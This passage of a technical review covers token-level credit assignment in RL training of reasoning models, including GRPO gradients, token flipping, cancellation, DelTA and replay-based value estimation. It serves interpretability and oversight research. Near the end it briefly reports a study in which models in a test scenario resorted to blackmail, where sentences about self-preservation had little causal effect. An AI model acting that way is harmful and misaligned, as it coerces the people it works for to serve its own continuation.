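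### Averages over many continuations

There is a simpler way to obtain a value gradient for text, and it needs neither smooth actions nor low entropy. Fix the prompt and everything written before token $t$. Let $h$ be an activation at that position, in any layer, and let $\tau$ stand for a possible continuation. The expected reward is

$$J(h) = \sum_\tau P(\tau; h)\,R(\tau)$$

Changing $h$ changes how likely each continuation is, but the checker gives the same reward to the same text. Only $P$ needs differentiating, and the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$ gives

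$$\nabla_h J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{k \ge t} \nabla_h \log \pi_\theta(o_k \mid s_k; h)\right]$$

This is the score-function identity used to derive the ordinary policy gradient, but with the gradient taken with respect to an activation instead of the parameters. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for hidden activations. The right-hand side is the reward-weighted hidden-state gradient averaged over continuations from one prefix, and it exactly equals the gradient of expected reward for discrete tokens and a pass-or-fail checker.

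The sum includes later tokens whose probabilities depend on $h$ through attention. At the final layer, only the term for $o_t$ remains, and its average is the exact value gradient. Asadulaev and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds on average, even though the links they rely on are zero. This average includes the effect through sampled tokens because the identity weights the continuations by their rewards. Their entropy bound limits the distance to a smooth stand-in for the model, but it doesn't bound the error in the averaged gradient.

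As in ordinary training, subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the gradient's scale from prompt to prompt. Because the standard deviation is computed from the same sampled rewards, this division also makes the equality slightly inexact.

The average can require many continuations. Suppose an activation affects 1,000 later tokens, and the derivative of each token's log-probability is +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The sum of these derivatives has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If half the continuations are right and the true gradient of expected reward is 0.05, the estimate from one trace has a standard deviation of about 1.6, more than 30 times the true gradient, even after subtracting the value as a baseline. Averaging about 1,000 continuations from the same prefix would reduce the standard error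 to the size of the gradient, and a usable estimate would need several times more. Ordinary training usually takes one continuation from each long prefix.

Another option is to train a critic and differentiate it. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes this outside language modelling, for recurrent policies, which carry a compact memory from step to step. The method trains the policy's hidden state to match the critic's gradient, because a suitable architecture alone does not guarantee that the hidden state will represent that gradient. For a reasoning model, this would bring back the separate critic network that GRPO removed.

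### What remains in a single trace

With one group advantage for the whole trace, no clipping and no drift penalty, the hidden-state gradient at position $t$ is

$$g_t = A \sum_{k \ge t} \nabla_{h_t} \log \pi_\theta(o_k \mid s_k)$$

The advantage $A$ is the same in every term, so it factors out of the sum. Dividing by the length of the trace doesn't change this. Everything to the right of $A$ describes how the probability of the text depends on the activations and contains no information about the reward.

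Suppose a bug made the checker mark a correct trace as wrong, changing its group advantage from +1 to −1. Every token's gradient in the trace would reverse direction and keep its length. If the advantage instead went from +1.73 to −0.58, every gradient would reverse and shrink to about a third of its length. In both cases, a heat map of gradient lengths scaled to its own maximum would look the same as before, so it can't show whether the checker accepted or rejected the answer.

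Right and wrong traces can have different profiles because they contain different text. A researcher who finds such a difference learns something about how the model writes right and wrong answers, but could have learned it without using the rewards.

If two traces share their first 200 tokens and then diverge, one to a right answer and one to a wrong one, each shared token has the same credit in both, because credit depends only on what the model would do on average from that point. But the final-layer gradients at those tokens point in opposite directions, because the advantages have opposite signs. At lower layers, the later text also changes the gradients.

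Because of clipping and the drift penalty, real profiles aren't exactly proportional. The factoring argument also covers only one trace at a time, but in a parameter update, gradients from different tokens and traces can reinforce or oppose each other.

None of this rules out a correlation between gradient size and credit. A model's text might depend most strongly on the positions where the choice of token is important. But any such correlation would depend on the model and task, so it would have to be measured.

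### Low entropy and small credit

The entropy bound on the missing part of the gradient is tightest at low-entropy positions, but credit is also small there. As shown above, the mean squared credit at a position is at most half its entropy, so root-mean-square credit cannot exceed $\sqrt{H_t/2}$. The bound on the missing part is also proportional to $\sqrt{H_t}$. If entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the bound on the error falls tenfold, and so does the cap on credit, from 0.5 to 0.05. A small absolute error therefore doesn't show that the signal is accurate relative to the credit it is meant to measure.

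The bound allows the largest errors where entropy is high. The choice of token can matter most there, for example when a proof could proceed by either of two methods, so a person checking the trace would most want a strong guarantee at these points. The bound doesn't show that the gradient is actually wrong there.

### From a slope to a token's credit

Even an exact value gradient isn't yet a credit for a token. It belongs to the activations from which the model chooses, so at a given position it is the same vector whether the model then writes "7" or "1". At the final layer, the averaged logit pushes give its form as

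$$\nabla_{h_t} V = \sum_v p_v A_v\, w_v$$

where $w_v$ is the row of the output matrix for token $v$. The credits $A_v$ of all the candidates are mixed together in one vector. Its length can't separate the good digit from the bad one. Recovering the credit of "7" means extracting its own coefficient from the sum and dividing by its probability, which brings back the noise problem for rare tokens.

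A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, and replacing one token with another is a large change. Suppose a single activation $h$ controls the choice between "7" and "1". The probability of "7" is $1/(1+e^{-h})$, and the success rate is 0.6 after "7" and zero after "1". At $h = 3.89$, the probability of "7" is 0.98 and the overall success rate is 0.588. The slope of the success rate there is about 0.012, so by a straight-line estimate, setting $h$ to zero would lower the success rate by about 0.046. The actual drop is 0.288, because the probability of "7" falls to 0.5 and the success rate to 0.3. The gradient underestimates the effect more than sixfold because the slope is small when the probability is already close to 1.

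*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty for the related question of how much each prompt token supports a fixed response. The method runs the model on the original prompt and again with selected tokens masked. It then replaces the derivative at each operation with the slope of the line between the operation's values in the two runs, so that the tokens' contributions sum to the measured change in the response's log-probability. On MATH problems with Qwen3-8B, an open model, the method scores 0.232 on RISE, a deletion test of faithfulness where lower is better. The best of six other methods scores 0.349.

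A positive score in their work means that a word made this response more likely, so a misleading phrase in the question would get a large positive score for supporting a wrong answer. Handling large changes more accurately improves a measure of influence on the outcome, but it can't supply the reward.

### The experiments on checkpoints

Asadulaev and colleagues tested a prediction about whole models rather than tokens. If the backward pass carries a value gradient, reinforcement learning should help most when it starts from saved pretraining checkpoints where this signal is strong and reward can still increase. They multiply an estimate of usable signal by what they call reachable headroom. Headroom is small if the model never produces good answers, because training has nothing to reinforce, or if nearly all its answers are already good.

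The experiments used checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, taken every 50,000 steps from 50,000 to 1 million. Each prompt contains one of the labels A, B, C or D, and the model has to copy it. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Unlike a checker's verdict, this reward is a smooth function of the logits, so its true gradient could be computed and compared with the training signal. GRPO ran for 10, 20, 25 or 30 updates from each checkpoint.

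The predictor had a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.60 with the average gain. Combined with each checkpoint's reward before training, it had a correlation of about 0.73 with the reward after training. If the 20 checkpoints were independent, the 95% interval for the 0.60 would be very roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The 0.73 overstates how well the predictor works, because a checkpoint's reward after training includes the reward it started with.

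The task barely tests the claim about credit over time, because the answer is one token and the measured signal is the gradient of that token's own log-probability, with no contribution from later tokens. The comparison with the true gradient is also easy to pass. The gradient of $p(y^*)$, the probability of the correct label, is $p(y^*)$ times the gradient of its logarithm, so whenever the model samples the correct label, the training signal is a multiple of the same vector by construction. It is also unclear how samples for one prompt received different group advantages, because the reward as defined is the same whichever label the model samples.

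They also compared the error in the costate with the entropy bound on OLMo-2, using the same reward. They call the set-up "controlled and partially toy-like", and they tested no long reasoning traces. The correlations are modest evidence that something about gradients and headroom predicts which checkpoints respond to training, but they provide no evidence that gradients locate the helpful tokens in a solution.

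### Averaging over components instead of tokens

The averaged estimator is more naturally used to find which parts of a network matter for reasoning. Circuit discovery is the search for a small set of components that produces a given behaviour. Gradient-based versions are usually limited to a single pass through the network, because an ordinary derivative can't be taken through a sampled chain of thought. The score-function identity avoids this problem. One gives each component a coefficient that blends its normal value with its value on an altered prompt, then estimates how the expected outcome changes with that coefficient.

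The same mathematics can give usable results for neurons but very little for the word at position 3,000 of a long trace. A component such as a neuron is present at every token of every trace, so thousands of traces can inform one estimate, but a particular token position in a long trace usually occurs only once.

Li and colleagues tested a method of this kind, Integrated Policy Gradient. For each component, they multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by the trace's advantage and average over sampled traces. To address the underestimation in the example above, they repeat this while scaling the activation up from zero in ten steps. They then add the results over all tokens. Their components are either individual activations, which they call neurons, or features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using features, only a few of which are active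 at once.

In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model tuned for mathematics, setting the top-ranked features to zero cut accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 63.0% to 28.8%. Removing random features cut it only to 59.8%. On a test without reasoning tasks, removing the top-ranked features lowered the score from 12.1 to 10.8, a smaller drop than removing random features caused. Li and colleagues also compared their top neurons with a reference set, built by switching off random groups of neurons and measuring which losses hurt accuracy most. The overlap was 0.305, compared with at most 0.091 for three standard attribution methods and 0.064 for random choice. For a distilled reasoning model with traces of about 4,000 tokens, it was 0.246. The method therefore finds components that affect performance, though roughly 70% of its top neurons lie outside the reference set.

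The gains from amplifying components are smaller. Strengthening the selected neurons raised MATH accuracy from 63.0% to 65.8%, while the three standard methods reached 64.0% to 64.8%. These main results use scores from a learned reward model. A separate comparison used a rule that checks only correctness, and accuracy there reached 64.2%, no better than the standard methods.

Li and colleagues report high variance when they estimate the scores from ten or fewer questions. They sampled only three or five traces per question, so they rely mostly on averaging over the dataset to reduce the variance. In long chains of thought, a small change early on can also lead the model to write entirely different text, and a local slope may then be a poor predictor of the effect of removing a component. The ablation results suggest that the scores are still useful for components in a small model despite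 this risk. But the final scores are sums over all tokens, so they identify a feature that matters for correct answers without showing which sentence it helped in.

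## Which tokens training updates strengthen

A training step combines the gradients of many tokens from many traces, so a token's own gradient alone doesn't determine whether that token becomes more or less likely. Comparing each token's probability before and after the step measures the change directly. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* for GRPO training on maths problems, using three open models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Nearly half of the tokens changed in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, with many tokens in correct traces becoming less likely and many in incorrect traces becoming more likely.

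Cheng and colleagues call this token flipping. They counted a token as boosted if its log-probability rose by more than one millionth, and as suppressed if it fell by more than that. Right and wrong traces had very similar proportions of boosted and suppressed tokens, and the changes were similar in size. GRPO's advantages, which are positive for every token of a right trace and negative for every token of a wrong one, therefore indicate the wrong direction of update for nearly half of the tokens.

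The threshold is so low that a tiny change counts as much as a large one, and some of the flips could be numerical noise. But removing the incorrect traces from the loss made flips much rarer, which suggests that most flips come from correct and incorrect traces affecting each other through the update.

### How tokens affect each other

Let $g_j$ be the token gradient of token $j$. A plain gradient step moves the parameters along the advantage-weighted sum of all the token gradients in the batch:

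$$\theta' - \theta = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k} A_k\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of tokens and $A_k$ is the group advantage of the trace that contains token $k$. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of token $j$ is the inner product of $g_j$ with this movement:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{k\neq j} A_k\, g_j\cdot g_k\Big)$$

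The first term is the token's effect on itself, and it always has the same sign as the token's advantage. The sum contains the effects of all the other tokens, which Cheng and colleagues call coupling. If two tokens' gradients point in similar directions, reinforcing one token also reinforces the other. A token flips when the sum has the opposite sign to the first term and is larger in magnitude, so that the total change goes against the token's advantage.

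Each update in their experiments used 256 traces, so the sum has a great many terms, but most are close to zero. To find the ones that matter, they looked only at the gradient for the output matrix. With $h$ for the final-layer activations, the inner product for this matrix splits into two factors:

$$g_j \cdot g_k \approx (h_j\cdot h_k)\,\big[(e_{o_j}-p_j)\cdot(e_{o_k}-p_k)\big]$$

The first factor measures how similar the network's activations are at the two positions. The second compares the pushes on the logits. If both positions contain the same token $o$, the second factor is

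$$(1-p_j(o))\,(1-p_k(o)) + \sum_{v\neq o} p_j(v)\,p_k(v)$$

Cheng and colleagues keep only the first term, the product. The sum they omit is never negative, and it is small when the two positions have different alternatives. Two occurrences of a word that each had a probability of 0.2 give a product of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while two at 0.99 give 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Identical tokens therefore interact most when the model gave both a low probability.

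Different tokens usually have little effect on each other, because the model gives each a low probability at the other's position. Tokens that compete at the same point are an exception. In the earlier example of 17 × 6, where the model gave "102" a probability of 0.6 and "112" a probability of 0.3, the second factor for this pair is −0.44. The trace with "112" has a negative advantage, so its term raises the probability of "102".

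Updating the output matrix alone only roughly approximates updating the whole network. It moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as a full update did, which is enough to study the general pattern but gives the wrong direction for the other 30%.

### A shared phrase that cancels

Suppose a model produces two correct traces, each with an advantage of +1, and two incorrect traces, each with an advantage of −1. All four contain the word "check" in the phrase "let us check". Only the correct traces contain "modulo", while "substitute" appears in both correct traces and one incorrect trace.

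Each word occurs at most once per trace and has a probability of 0.2 wherever it occurs, and the alternatives at different positions don't overlap. Each activation has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the activation at any other occurrence of the same word. A word's own term is then ±0.64, and every other occurrence contributes ±0.576. The table omits the common factor $\eta/N$.

| Word | Found in | Trace examined | Own term | Other occurrences | Total |
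|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | all four traces | right | +0.64 | −0.576 | +0.064 |
| check | all four traces | wrong | −0.64 | +0.576 | −0.064 |
| modulo | both right traces | right | +0.64 | +0.576 | +1.216 |
| substitute | both right, one wrong | wrong | −0.64 | +1.152 | +0.512 |

In a right trace, "check" and "modulo" have the same advantage, and their own terms in the update are equal, but the update raises "modulo" 19 times as much. This is because "check" is in a phrase that right and wrong traces share, so their contributions to it almost cancel. In the wrong trace, "substitute" becomes more likely despite its negative advantage, because the contributions from the two right traces outweigh its own term.

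The large terms for "check" nearly cancel, so small interactions with other tokens can make the total positive or negative, whichever trace the word is in. This may also help explain why flips are so common.

Cheng and colleagues propose that GRPO assigns credit to individual tokens without explicitly computing it. Under their cancellation hypothesis, updates from features that right and wrong traces share mostly cancel, while features more common in right traces are reinforced. The remaining update in any direction in parameter space is proportional to the covariance between a trace's advantage and the component of its gradient in that direction.

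A word's covariance with success doesn't prove that the word helped. A model might write "which confirms" after it has already found the answer, and those words would then be more common in correct traces without causing the success. The policy gradient corrects for this only on average over many samples, and a single batch rarely contains enough.

One comparison gives the hypothesis some qualitative support. The researchers made two updates from the same checkpoint and batch, one using only the correct traces and the other using all the traces. The update from correct traces mainly boosted formatting and template tokens. The update that included incorrect traces gave a larger share of the boost to nouns, verbs and conjunctions. These words look more like reasoning, but a word's part of speech doesn't establish how much credit it deserves.

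### Removing coupled tokens from the loss

Cheng and colleagues tested coupling by intervening on the loss. For each candidate token, they compared its log-probability after a normal update with its log-probability after an update that left a chosen set of other tokens out of the loss. If the log-probability was higher after the normal update, the omitted tokens had raised it.

Randomly chosen tokens boosted the candidate in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance. Tokens that were identical to the candidate and that the model had predicted with low confidence boosted it in about 75% of cases, with an average gain of 0.03 in log-probability. Sets that met only one of these conditions had rates of 66% and 43%.

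This is better evidence for coupling than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the loss and observed the result. It measures training influence over a single step. The 75% shouldn't be treated as a general constant because, according to the formula, coupled tokens in wrong traces push a candidate down, so the rate depends on which traces the omitted tokens come from.

The test used plain gradient descent, which keeps the tokens' contributions additive, as the formula requires. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a token's effect depends on the other tokens in the batch. At Adam's first step, the rescaling leaves little more than the gradient's sign. Suppose one token contributes +5 to a parameter's gradient and another contributes −4. The sum is +1, and Adam moves the parameter up by one standard step. Without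 the second token the sum is +5, and Adam makes the same move, so the second token seems to have no effect on that parameter.

### Whether boosted tokens have higher value

If cancellation assigns credit, boosted tokens should raise the chance of a correct answer more than suppressed ones do. Cheng and colleagues tested this by replay, running 256 continuations from just before each sampled token and 256 from just after it. The difference in success rates estimates the token's advantage. They divided it by one minus the token's probability to compare the token with the model's other choices at that point.

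Boosted tokens had a higher average value than suppressed ones, in both right and wrong traces. The result for wrong traces is more informative, because an update based on the reward alone would suppress every token in them. On average, then, whether a token is boosted or suppressed gives some information about its value that the trace's reward does not.

The difference is very small, however. The value gaps are reported in units of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of success. At a success rate of 50%, the difference between two sets of 256 continuations has a standard error of about 0.044, so a gap this small can be detected only by averaging over thousands of tokens. Most tokens have almost no credit, so a small average gap doesn't count against the hypothesis. But it doesn't show that any particular boosted token helped.

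The gap was largest among the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy, and smaller when the selection was narrower or included the remaining low-entropy tokens. It also grew with larger batches or more traces per prompt, which fits the idea that cancellation requires comparing many traces.

The gap shrank, and in some conditions reversed, when nearly all the traces in a group were wrong or nearly all were right. With one right trace among eight, GRPO gives the right one an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. Without a second right trace for comparison, the update can't separate the useful parts of the first from its quirks, so it reinforces both. This is a serious limitation for oversight because rewards are sparse when a model is starting to solve problems it used to fail, which is when a developer would particularly want to know what training is rewarding.

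The researchers also changed how training groups the traces. They sampled 1,024 traces at a time and used them in four successive updates. Training software often splits a prompt's traces between such updates at random. Putting right and wrong traces into separate updates made performance worse. Keeping each prompt's traces together and balancing right against wrong raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six maths benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0%, though training without these changes had collapsed. The average for Qwen3-4B-Base rose only from 49.1% to 50.8%. These experiments show that learning depends on which traces share an update, although scores can improve for many reasons.

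### The update as a linear discriminator

Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *DelTA*, arrive at nearly the same formula and read it as a classifier. They average the token gradients from right traces, weighted by advantage, to get a vector $\mu_+$, and do the same for wrong traces to get $\mu_-$. With $M_+$ and $M_-$ for the total weight on each side, the update is proportional to

$$M_+\mu_+ - M_-\mu_-$$

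A token becomes more likely if its gradient has a positive inner product with this vector and less likely if the inner product is negative. The update therefore acts as a linear discriminator, which sorts points by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. This applies to any possible next token in any context, including tokens the model never sampled.

Zhang and colleagues argue that formatting and other common patterns dominate both averages and dilute the rarer directions that distinguish right traces from wrong ones. This can be consistent with the cancellation hypothesis, because subtracting one average from the other completely removes the part they share only if the total weights are equal.

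Whether the updates to a phrase shared by right and wrong traces cancel depends on how the loss averages over tokens. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gives every token in a group equal weight, however long its trace. Suppose two right traces have 1,000 tokens each, two wrong ones have 1,500 each, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The total weights are then 2,000 for the right traces and 3,000 for the wrong ones. If commas are equally frequent in all four traces, the net update makes commas less likely simply because the wrong traces are longer. Standard GRPO divides by trace length, which makes the total weights equal, so the updates to commas cancel. If a phrase occurs exactly once in each trace, its updates cancel under DAPO but not under GRPO, because dividing by length gives the phrase more weight in the shorter right traces.

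DelTA tries to sharpen the contrast. It gives a token a higher weight if the token's gradient is closer to the average for its own side than to the other average. It then recomputes the averages with these weights, scores the tokens again and limits the final weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. To save computation, it represents each token's gradient by the final-layer activations multiplied by one minus the token's probability.

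On seven maths benchmarks, DelTA averaged 28.40% with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 22.95% for DAPO and 25.14% for the best other method tested. With Qwen3-14B-Base, DelTA scored 39.91%, compared with 37.29% for the best other method.

The control experiments are more useful for interpretation. On four of the benchmarks, DelTA averaged 23.27% and DAPO 19.05%. Random weights in the same range averaged 18.34%. Weights based only on how close a token was to its own side's average gave 17.94%, so the comparison with the other side appears to be essential. In another test, the researchers trained on only half of the tokens. Training on the half with the highest weights did better than training on all the tokens, training on a random half did about as well as ordinary DAPO, and training on the half with the lowest weights soon collapsed.

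The weights contain information that matters for training, but they aren't credits. They measure how typical a token is of correct or wrong traces, not whether it helped. If a sound but difficult method often appears in wrong traces, the words that introduce it can get a high weight, just as a common mistake can. The weights also depend on the batch, because the averages for correct and wrong traces would be different if the model had sampled other traces.

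### How repeated updates change which tokens dominate

Developers often make several updates from one set of traces, because generating text can be cheap compared with training on it. With each update, the model moves further from the version that wrote the traces. GRPO keeps track of this with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{current probability of the token}}{\text{probability when the model sampled it}}$$

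It multiplies the token's gradient by $\rho$, but drops the token's term once $\rho$ has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours. Cheng and colleagues, for example, drop the term when $\rho$ rises above 1.28 for tokens in correct traces or falls below 0.8 for tokens in incorrect ones.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) uses this rule to explain two findings that seem to conflict. Some researchers got better results by updating only high-entropy tokens, while others found that low-probability tokens could dominate the update and destabilise training. These are largely the same tokens, since a token at a high-entropy position often has a low probability. But the high-entropy experiments made 16 updates from each set of traces, while the low-probability experiments made two.

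For a small random change in the logits, the variance of the ratio is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\rho) \approx \kappa^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $p$ is the token's original probability and $\kappa$ reflects the size of the change. Measured ratios gave an exponent of 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2. If $\kappa$ is 0.3, a token with a probability of 0.2 has a ratio with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the upper limit of 1.28 is only about 1.2 standard deviations away. For a token with a probability of 0.95, the limit is almost 19 standard deviations away.

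In the first few updates, unlikely tokens dominate the gradient because the push on their logits is large. Later, clipping removes many of them, and more likely tokens dominate instead. Measurements of gradient size during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B show this reversal. The paper also gives an exact formula for it. The formula assumes a particular distribution for the probability ratio and a linear relation between the ratio's logarithm and the advantage, but the measured reversal doesn't depend on those assumptions. The reversal plausibly explains the conflicting findings, though those experiments may differ in other relevant ways besides the number of updates.

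A token can therefore contribute a large part of the first update and nothing to the tenth, even though its text, reward and group advantage are unchanged. Its probability may keep changing even when it contributes nothing, because updates from coupled tokens can still affect it.

### Resets and agent tasks

Some methods include only selected tokens in the loss. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ask the model to find the first mistake in one of its own failed traces. Their method, SRPO, then samples several new continuations from just before that step and trains the model only on the new text. The continuations share everything before that point, so any difference in their outcomes must come from the new text.

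To measure how strongly training acts on each token, they use the size of the push on its logit:

$$\frac{|A|}{T}\,(1-p)$$

$T$ is the number of the trace's tokens that enter the loss. In a coding experiment with the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, this signal was larger after resets than in ordinary traces at 10 of 11 training steps, typically by a factor of 1.21. Samanta and colleagues attribute the increase to the loss covering less text. Halving $T$ doubles the signal on every remaining token, including the useless ones, so a stronger gradient here doesn't mean the method found the right tokens.

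The comparison also leaves out prompts where either group had no gradient. Resets narrow down where credit can lie, but 65% to 88% of the reset groups had the same outcome in every continuation and so contributed no gradient, compared with 31% to 66% of the ordinary groups.

In agent tasks, a model alternates between private reasoning and short actions that change an environment. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, looked for training signal in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where actions made up about 4% of the tokens. They computed an energy for each position from the logits $z$ of a frozen reference model:

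$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

One analysis treats high energy as a sign of uncertainty and compares each prompt's average energy with how much the rewards varied between its traces. The rank correlation was 0.537 for action tokens and indistinguishable from zero for reasoning tokens.

The reasoning may still have been important. A few decisive tokens could easily have little effect on an average over 96% of the tokens, and the reasoning may have determined the action before the model wrote the action. The correlation is also between prompts, so it can't be used to identify which action in a trace helped, and the variance of the reward has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish helpful actions from harmful ones.

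Energy is a questionable measure of uncertainty because it depends partly on an offset in the logits that has no effect on what the model writes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the first set has an energy of −2.4 and the second has an energy of −12.4.

Giving less weight to reasoning tokens and more to high-energy actions nevertheless improved results. With PPO, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban rose from 26.2% to 37.5%.

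### When only an adapter trains

Many researchers save memory by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter, which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a layer's weight matrix. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) argues that several common ways of weighting tokens become uninformative under LoRA. These include surprisal (the negative logarithm of a token's probability), the drop in entropy after a token, and the difference between the token's log-probability in the current and the original model.

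He argues that the adapter changes the output only slightly, so surprisal and entropy mostly reflect the original model's uncertainty, and the differences between the two models are close to zero everywhere. Methods of this kind usually add a small constant to each score and scale the results to sum to 1. When the scores are tiny, the choice of constant can determine how credit is distributed. Suppose three tokens have scores of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0009. With a constant of 0.01, their weights are 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, which is nearly uniform. With a negligible constant, the weights are 0.08, 0.17 and 0.75, so the last token gets most of the credit.

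This is a good reason to check how concentrated the weights are before interpreting them, as Lafuente-Mercado recommends. But LoRA may not be the cause, because a low rank restricts the directions in which the adapter can change a layer, not the size of the change. A short run that trains all the parameters at a low learning rate could also leave the two models nearly identical, and a long LoRA run could make them differ substantially.

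His alternative, ARCA, runs the model with the adapter on and off and weights each token by the length of the difference between the two final-layer activations. In a small experiment with Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems, these weights were neither nearly uniform nor concentrated on a few tokens, and he reports that accuracy was competitive with the other methods. The weights show where training so far has changed the model's activations, but they have no sign, so a weight may be large at a token that training has made worse.

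LoRA also affects coupling. The inner products in the formula for $\Delta\log p_j$ include only the parameters that training can change, so two tokens may interact differently through an adapter than through the full set of weights. Even with the same traces and rewards, training an adapter and training every weight could make different tokens more likely.

### Recording what an update changed

For oversight, the simplest and most dependable measure is the change in a token's log-probability, computed with one pass over the text before the update and one after. The measured change includes the effects of coupling, clipping, the optimiser and any adapter, so there is no need to approximate the gradient. It shows which tokens the update strengthened in that context, but not whether strengthening them was warranted.

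The number describes one update, and it is hard to interpret without a record of the other traces in the batch, the state of the optimiser and the parameters that were free to change. In the example with four traces, "check" fell slightly in a wrong trace. If the other wrong trace had not contained "check", it would have risen in this one by 0.512, as "substitute" did, even though this trace's advantage and text would have been the same.

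A developer who suspects that training is rewarding a habit, such as guessing the answer format, would learn little from one occurrence. The developer could learn more by adding up the changes in the probability of a phrase typical of the habit over many batches and contexts. A steady rise would show that training is strengthening the habit. To find out whether the habit also makes right answers more likely, the developer would need to have the model continue the text with and without the phrase and compare the answers.

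## Measuring a token's effect by replaying the trace

Replaying a trace means restarting generation from one point in it many times and counting how often the answer is right. Cheng and colleagues used this method to compare boosted and suppressed tokens. It doesn't depend on assumptions about gradients, entropy or attention, so it is the nearest thing researchers have to a reference measurement of credit. However, it takes a lot of compute, and its estimates are noisy.

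When a model writes a self-contained answer, the state is just the text so far, so a researcher can feed that text back to the model as often as they like. Few other areas of reinforcement learning allow this. A robot, for example, can't return to the exact state it was in ten seconds ago.

### Replacing the critic with extra continuations

In *VinePPO*, which dates from 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues used replay inside a training run. Instead of training a critic to predict values, they sampled $K$ extra continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ from each point in a trace and averaged the rewards:

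$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

The advantage is the change in this estimate from one point to the next:

$$\hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The extra continuations serve only to estimate values, and the model doesn't train on them.

Zhang's survey gives a different formula for the same method, $R - \hat V(s_t)$, which is the final reward minus the value before the token. This formula also produces the correct gradient on average, but it doesn't isolate the token's effect. Suppose a correct trace with a reward of 1 contains a filler word, and the value is 0.4 both before and after it. The original formula gives the word a weight of 0, while the survey's formula gives it 0.6, because it includes everything that went well later in the trace.

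Kazemnejad and colleagues computed one advantage for each reasoning step, rather than for each token, and gave it to every token in the step. By default, they sampled nine continuations from each point. At a success rate of 50%, the difference between two averages of nine has a standard error of about 0.24, so the estimate for any one step is mostly noise. Training still works because the estimates are unbiased and the errors average out over many traces.

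To check their value estimates, the researchers ran 256 continuations from each step and treated the result as the true value. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the estimates from nine continuations were correct 70% to 90% of the time, while PPO's critic improved slowly to 65%. Most of the correct nine-continuation estimates must come from points where the outcome is nearly settled. If the true value is 0.5, nine continuations can get no closer than 4/9 or 5/9, which are both more than 0.05 away. The researchers also found that most steps have little or no advantage.

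### What to change in the trace

Comparing continuations from just before and just after a token estimates its credit relative to the model's own average behaviour. In the earlier example, where the model writes "7" with probability 0.98 and "1" otherwise, this gives "7" a credit of 0.012.

Forcing the model to write a chosen alternative and then letting it continue measures the contrast between two particular tokens. The contrast between "7" and "1" is 0.6, because the success rate is 60% with "7" and zero with "1". If the alternative is very unlikely, the continuations start from text the model would hardly ever produce, so they are weak evidence about its normal behaviour.

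A token's credit equals $1 - p$ times its contrast with the average alternative, where $p$ is the token's probability. The model's logits give $p$ exactly, so a researcher can measure the large contrast and scale it down. With 25 continuations after "7" and 25 after "1", the contrast has a standard error of about 0.1. Multiplying by $1 - p = 0.02$ gives the credit of "7" with a standard error of about 0.002. Dividing the same 50 continuations between the points just before and just after "7" would give a standard error of about 0.14, which is 70 times larger. The reduction in error is greatest for likely tokens and disappears for unlikely ones.

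Deleting or masking text tests whether the rest of the trace depends on it, but a model that continues from the edited text may write the deleted step again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) measures this with a resilience score, the number of times one must resample before a sentence's content stops reappearing. The remaining difference in the output reflects the absence of that content only after it stops reappearing.

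Text that a researcher writes by hand raises a further problem, because the model might never have written it. Macar compared such edits with resampling, in which the model generates the replacement itself, and found that the edits had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks. In another test, models could resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on whether they did, although a person reading the trace might well have taken those sentences as the motive.

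### How many continuations a measurement needs

Each continuation is either right or wrong, so an average of $n$ continuations has variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, where $\theta$ is the true success rate. The variance of a difference between two independent sets of continuations is the sum of their variances. Near $\theta = 0.5$, with $n$ continuations in each set, the standard error of the difference is therefore $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. A difference $d$ is distinguishable from zero at the 95% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which requires

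$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5}{d^2} \approx \frac{1.92}{d^2}$$

This is about 190 continuations in each set for a difference of 0.10, and about 19,000 for a difference of 0.01. An experiment of this size would still miss a true effect of exactly $d$ half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many continuations. Points with a success rate close to 0 or 1 need fewer, because the outcomes there vary less.

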